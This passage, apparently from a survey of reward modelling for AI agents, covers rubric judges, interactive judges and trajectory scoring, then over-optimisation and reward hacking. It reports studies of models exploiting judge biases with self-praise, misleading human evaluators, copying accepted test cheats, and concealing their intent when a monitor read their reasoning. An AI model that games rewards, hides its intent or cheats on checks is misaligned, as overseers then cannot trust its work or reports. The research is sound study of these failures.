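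This is modest evidence about preferences. The researchers picked the value of *α* that gave the highest correlation, so the mixture couldn't do worse than either score alone. The models' scores for following instructions ranged over 24 points and their scores for solving problems over 15, so at 0.4 the two contribute about equally to the differences between models. The 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that people give instructions 40% of the weight. Most importantly, the ratings describe whole models, and the voters weren't applying these 30 instructions. A model that keeps its lines short may also do other things that voters like.

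### Scoring work against a rubric

Linters can measure some properties of code, such as how many branches it has. For qualities they can't measure, such as whether a web page looks cluttered, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a judge model score the work against it.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent for a page where customers can order coffee. A person or a language model first turns the request into criteria, for example that the order button adds a drink to the basket, that the prices are the ones in the request and that the text is easy to read on a phone. The judge model receives the request, the code and perhaps some screenshots, and gives each criterion *i* a score *s*ᵢ. A program can then combine these using weights *w*ᵢ that reflect each criterion's importance:

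*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

If the button has weight 3 and scores 10, the prices have weight 2 and score 5, and the text has weight 1 and scores 8, then *R* is 48/6, or 8. Reinforcement learning can use *R* as the reward. Developers can also generate several pages, keep the one with the highest *R* and train the model to imitate it.

The Qwen team's instructions to its judge, printed in *The Verification Horizon*, are meant to prevent overly generous scores. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. A partly met criterion can get at most 7, a feature that exists but doesn't work gets between 2 and 5, and the judge should choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The team found that with rubrics, human raters also agreed with each other more and were less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

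More detailed instructions don't always improve a judge. In another experiment, agents wrote whole programs from a description, and a judge wrote its own checklist, examined each program and gave it an overall score, which the researchers compared with the results of existing tests. At first the judge often read the code without running it, and it sometimes repaired bugs before scoring the program or explained away failed tests. The researchers revised its instructions to prevent these faults. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of tasks on which the judge and the tests picked the same program as the best rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures, and the share fell to 59.6%.

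The Qwen team prefers the judge's overall score to the share of checklist items that a program passes, because some items matter more than others. In the team's own results, the share matched the tests better in the first three versions, and the overall score matched them better in the fourth and fifth.

### Ranking models and comparing pages

The Qwen team tested its rubric judge on web pages that eight models had built for 671 requests. Each request had about 26 criteria. More than half concerned functions and content, which are mostly matters of outcome, and about 35% concerned appearance, layout and ease of use. The judge was given the source code and screenshots of each page. The researchers compared its scores with human verdicts on the ranking of the eight models and on 15,698 pairs of pages.

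| Judge model | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40% to 41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 34% to 36% |

Ties are the most likely explanation for the agreement rates below 50% in the last column, because a judge that usually preferred the worse page could hardly rank the models so well. People may call two pages equally good, while a judge that combines 26 scores will almost always put one slightly ahead. If each of these cases counts as a disagreement, the rates will be low even for a fairly good judge. For example, if people called 40% of the pairs equal and the judge called none equal, the judge would have agreed with them on 57% to 69% of the rest. The published results don't separate ties from real disagreements, so the true rate for pairs without ties could be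 higher or lower.

Whatever the share of ties, judging single pages is harder than ranking models, because errors on single pages tend to cancel out when averaged over many requests. Suppose one model's pages are better by 0.3 points on average, but the difference the judge sees varies between requests with a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge will prefer the better model's page only 56% of the time. Over 671 requests, however, the standard error of the average difference is less than 0.08 points, so the judge will almost always rank the two models correctly.

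A developer who wants to know which model is best can rely on a judge's ranking of the models. Training depends more on individual comparisons, since an agent learns from differences between its own attempts at the same request. A judge that is better for one purpose may be worse for the other. For example, Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models slightly better than Qwen3.7-Plus but agreed with people on fewer individual comparisons.

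*The Verification Horizon* reports that different judge models and instructions produced almost the same rankings, and presents this as a sign that the method is robust. The agreement shows that the choice of model and instructions matters little. But judges that miss the same problems will also agree, and all of these judges worked from the same code and screenshots.

### Judges that operate the page

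Screenshots can't show whether a menu closes or whether a form accepts an invalid address. The code gives some clues, but a feature that looks right in the code may not work when someone uses it. The Qwen team therefore built a second judge that operates the page.

A program first collects information about the page, such as its buttons and the keys it responds to. A model uses this to plan a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens. The judge model then scores the page against the rubric, using the source code and frames from the recording. Planning everything in advance takes less computation than letting an agent choose each action in turn, and it stops one mistake from leading to others. But the plan can't change if, for example, an unexpected pop-up covers the order button.

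The researchers used this interactive judge and two static judges as rewards for reinforcement learning. With the static judges, the models learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, the length of the code stayed stable and the models did better on test requests. According to the researchers, this is because extra code doesn't raise the interactive judge's score unless it changes what happens on the page. That is plausible, but the interactive judge also reads the source code, so models might still be able to raise their scores by writing longer code.

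They also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages for each request, and trained a model to imitate the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automatic benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545. The human result is more convincing, because repeating parts of the automatic evaluation could change a model's rating by up to 30 points. Neither result shows how much the judge contributed, because the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pages.

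The judge can also miss features that its planned actions never reach. When the planner saw the rubric beforehand, the ratings of both models tested this way rose by about 15 points. The Qwen team says neither kind of judge captures how smooth an animation feels or how polished the whole design is, which are among the things people notice most.

### Choosing examples by how the work proceeded

A finished patch doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. This matters when developers train a model to imitate successful trajectories, because the model learns the wasted steps along with the useful ones. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that solved the same task, one in 36 steps and the other in 73. The slower agent spent many of its steps interrupting commands or forcing them to stop.

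An October 2026 paper scores a trajectory with seven measures that a program can calculate from the trajectory's log, without a judge model. Each measure gives a value from 0 to 1.

| What earns a high value | Weight |
|---|---|
| The text the agent reads becomes less varied than at the start | 0.30 |
| Actions match the intention stated just before them | 0.25 |
| The agent works on fewer files towards the end | 0.10 |
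| It doesn't use one tool over and over | 0.10 |
| After an error, it changes its action or its files | 0.10 |
| It avoids obvious faults, such as repeating a failing command | 0.10 |
| It makes its first real edit 20% to 50% of the way through | 0.05 |

The total is a weighted average of the measures that apply, so error recovery is left out for a trajectory without errors. Most of the measures are simple formulas. The value for the timing of the first edit is exp(−*d*²/0.08), where *d* is the distance from the preferred range. A first edit 80% of the way through the trajectory is 0.3 outside that range and gets 0.32. For error recovery, changing the type of action after an error counts for half the value, and moving to different files counts for the other half.

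These are indirect signs of good work. Li and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a loop also reads text that grows less varied, and they rely on the other measures to catch this. They kept only measures that tended to rank successful attempts above failed ones at the same task. The score therefore favours conduct that goes with success, and a habit that annoys people but doesn't harm the result would not affect the score.

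To test the score, the researchers chose several sets of 1,024 successful trajectories from a public collection. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set and measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

| Trajectories used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| High scores, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
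| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o with a rubric | 28.4% |

Every trajectory had passed its tests, yet training on the lowest-scoring ones left the model worse than no training at all. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since training on the shortest trajectories didn't help. But each figure comes from one training run, and with 500 test tasks it has a standard error of about 2 points. The 5.8-point gap between training on the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring trajectories is probably real, while the 2.8-point gap between the highest-scoring and the random set could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also report that the benefit was largest on hard tasks, where the model solved 6.7% instead of 2.2%, but these percentages would fit 3 and 1 tasks out of 45.

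The training also affected how the models worked. The model trained on the highest-scoring trajectories averaged 51 steps per task, compared with 58 for the one trained on random trajectories and 63 for the one trained on the lowest-scoring. But after an error, it tried something different less often than the model trained on random trajectories, even though its training examples usually showed agents doing so.

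Five software-engineering students compared pairs of successful trajectories without knowing the scores. Their preferences matched the scores in 78.7% of 724 pairs. That figure excludes another 176 pairs in which the verdict changed when the two trajectories appeared in the opposite order. Counting those as half right would lower it to 73%. Only one student judged each pair, so the study didn't measure how often the students agreed with one another.

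Selecting with GPT-4o worked slightly better than selecting by the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would cost about $2,750 to judge the 38,382 trajectories that were short enough to use. Their program could score all 258,134 trajectories in the collection for less than a dollar.

Choosing examples carefully may matter less when there is time to train on all of them. The Qwen team used a judge to select 9,139 trajectories in which an agent had written a whole program. A model trained on these scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050, good and bad, gave 24.8.

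## What happens when an agent is trained against the learned score

Reinforcement learning applies the learned score at every update, whereas a developer who uses the score to choose training examples applies it once. Each update moves the agent towards behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that scores higher than it should. Quality usually rises with the score at first, but if training goes on long enough, quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, a common form of reward hacking.

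### The rise and the fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small models and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

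They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* is the average of log *π* − log *π*₀ over the trained policy's answers, where *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to an answer. With *d* as its square root, the gain in true quality followed one of two curves:

- **Best-of-*n* (generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score):** *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
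- **Reinforcement learning:** *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose a coffee robot uses best-of-*n* to choose among *n* plans, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Plans to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true quality |
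|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The robot does best when it chooses from about 148 plans. With 24 million, the plan it chooses is no better on average than one picked at random. In the real experiment, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the data to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation.

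Random error in the score can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the score has to be systematically wrong, most likely about behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The feeding robot's reward model made this kind of error when it kept giving reward as the spoon moved past the mouth.

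The experiment treats the labels as the truth, so it measures only how the small reward models' errors grow under optimisation. It leaves out raters' own mistakes, which add to those errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this large omission.

### Current reward models and rubrics

Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

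Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how many comparisons it takes to support a given amount of training. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* passes log *M*, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log *M* from 6.9 to 13.8, so the policy can safely move about twice as far, but the gain rises by only 41%. The proof assumes that researchers pick the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It therefore leaves open whether comparisons chosen during training could do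 better.

Rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company also scored the model on a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined to about 28%, while the training judge's score on the same test climbed to 72%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the training judge can't just have been too generous by a fixed amount. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak.

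*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better training judge helps but isn't enough. Three stronger models checked whether answers met the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

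The remaining problem was the rubric. When comparing answers with it, the three stronger models chose the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they chose the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about correctness or about leaving something out made up 8.6%. This imbalance would be a bigger problem in a rubric for conduct, because much of good conduct is avoiding things an agent should not do.

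### Learning to look well behaved

Scores for conduct are especially prone to over-optimisation because they usually depend on an observer's impression. A coffee robot may learn to hide a spill behind its body instead of avoiding it, much as OpenAI's simulated hand learned to block the camera.

An agent can also raise its score by describing its work as good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether a model would find them. The judge added half a point when an answer contained a particular feature, such as certain words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the bias, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell while the reward climbed. Exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended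 to begin sooner when the feature happened to accompany good answers early on. In one run with the self-praise bias, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bias.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with human evaluators. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. They didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

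| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the programs' correctness. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. Those programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on small tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Readability is part of conduct, and its decline helped to hide the faults.

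Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results. They found that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

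They repeated only one of the three settings, and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The switch to a newer model also matters, because accuracy no longer fell even when they kept the passages short, although the model then learned very little. In the programming task, roughly a third of the prompts had lost some text. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code, which is another possible reason the code was hard to read.

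The evaluators did make mistakes, but the experiment shows much less about ordinary training than it first seemed to. It shows what can happen when the agent can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Raters who judge conduct from a two-second clip may be in a similar position, but nobody has run the corrected experiment with them.

### A penalty for illegitimate shortcuts

A coding agent can pass its tests by finding and copying an existing fix. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt for illegitimate shortcuts. When the monitor found one, it reduced the reward for the text involved. An AI reviewer regularly inspected new attempts, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the list the monitor used.

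The table averages the results over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Successes obtained by shortcuts | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All successes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored agent is worse than the unmonitored one if judged by the tests alone. The unmonitored agent also showed a familiar pattern in which its pass rate could stay high late in training while its clean successes dropped sharply.

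The monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which successes were clean, so an agent that stopped taking shortcuts and an agent that found shortcuts missing from the list would both score well. Total successes fell by nearly 8 points, which suggests that the agent gave up some shortcuts, because an agent that had merely hidden them should have passed as many tests as before. But the table doesn't show how many of the additional clean successes were honest. A second monitor not used in training, or people reading a sample of the attempts, could check this.

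Earlier work by Baker and colleagues, cited in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), gives some reason to worry. A monitor read agents' reasoning and penalised cheating. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

### What accepted cheating teaches other agents

Vaid's own experiments, from November 2026, concern agents that work in teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests and told the agent to report a problem it couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

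Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, perhaps because they learned how from the record. Among agents with no cheat to copy, a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

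The models' weights were fixed, so the agents were copying what they had just read. The habit also faded when a new agent took over with only written notes. The result still matters for lenient judging, because a judge that accepts bad conduct rewards the agent responsible and also leaves a record that other agents can take as permission. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would do lasting damage if they entered a training set.

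### Fresh judgements on current behaviour

An obvious remedy for a reward model that fails on behaviour absent from its training data is to collect new judgements as the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is *βd* log *k* higher than with a single round. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *d* = 4, a single round gains 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 gain 1 each, or 4 in total. This assumes that every round starts afresh with the same *α* and *β*.

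In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, again using a large reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but the improvement slowed after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most robust choice, because policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

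In robotics, Tien and colleagues found that 50 rounds of new comparisons did not fix their robot's behaviour, so the evidence for this remedy is mixed. New comparisons also can't correct a fault that the raters never see, such as a spill hidden behind the robot.

### Groups of judges and changing criteria

An agent may find it harder to fool several reward models than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported early evidence for this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) confirmed that groups of reward models do better than single ones, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

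Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more judges stops helping. If each of *J* judges has errors with variance *σ*², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

*σ*² [1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.55*σ*², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5*σ*². Two independent judges would reduce it to 0.5*σ*².

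The judges' scores can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose every judge gives a coffee robot an extra point for nodding at people as it passes. The judges agree perfectly, and their scores would be the same if nodding deserved the point. Finding the error requires a check from outside the group. That check has errors too, and if only one noisy check is used, its errors look like errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

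Yang and colleagues tried a method that used fewer resources. At each training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model still got worse after its peak, but more slowly. Its score fell by 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria left out and 16.4 points with 50% left out, compared with 21.5 points when none were.

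### Limits on how far training goes

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which keeps the policy close to where it began. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At any distance from the start, the policy was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Limiting the distance can therefore prevent true quality from falling if the developer knows roughly where it peaks. The formula from Aouad and colleagues shows how the peak moves with more comparisons, but not where it lies for a new task.

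Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate the peak without outside judges. They measured how much more probability a model assigned to its own rubric-guided answers with the rubric than without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel's score was based on the same rubrics, so this method can't detect flaws in the rubrics themselves.

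A limit on average change also does little to prevent rare bad conduct. Suppose the coffee robot meets someone on a narrow staircase once in 100 trips, and training raises its chance of pushing past them from 1% to 100%. This adds only 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.05, to the KL divergence per trip, compared with the best value of 4 in the earlier example. MONA instead restricts the agent's incentive to prepare tricks over several steps.

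### Evaluation kept out of training

Researchers found most of the failures described here because they had a second measure that the agent wasn't trained on. This is good evidence for keeping some evaluation separate from training, although in most of these studies the second measure was another model. A separate measure detects over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it, and someone still has to act on the result.

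Separate human raters can share the training reward's weaknesses, which makes them a poor check. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues took no part in training, but they approved more wrong work after it for this reason. The researchers could tell only because they knew the right answers. For conduct, the final raters need to see more than the training raters did, such as a second camera angle, the full record of what the agent changed, or complaints from the people in the corridor.

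The separation also weakens with use. A developer who trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one that the separate raters like best has done best-of-10 selection against those raters. This is mild pressure compared with reinforcement learning, but it accumulates if the same raters choose at every release.
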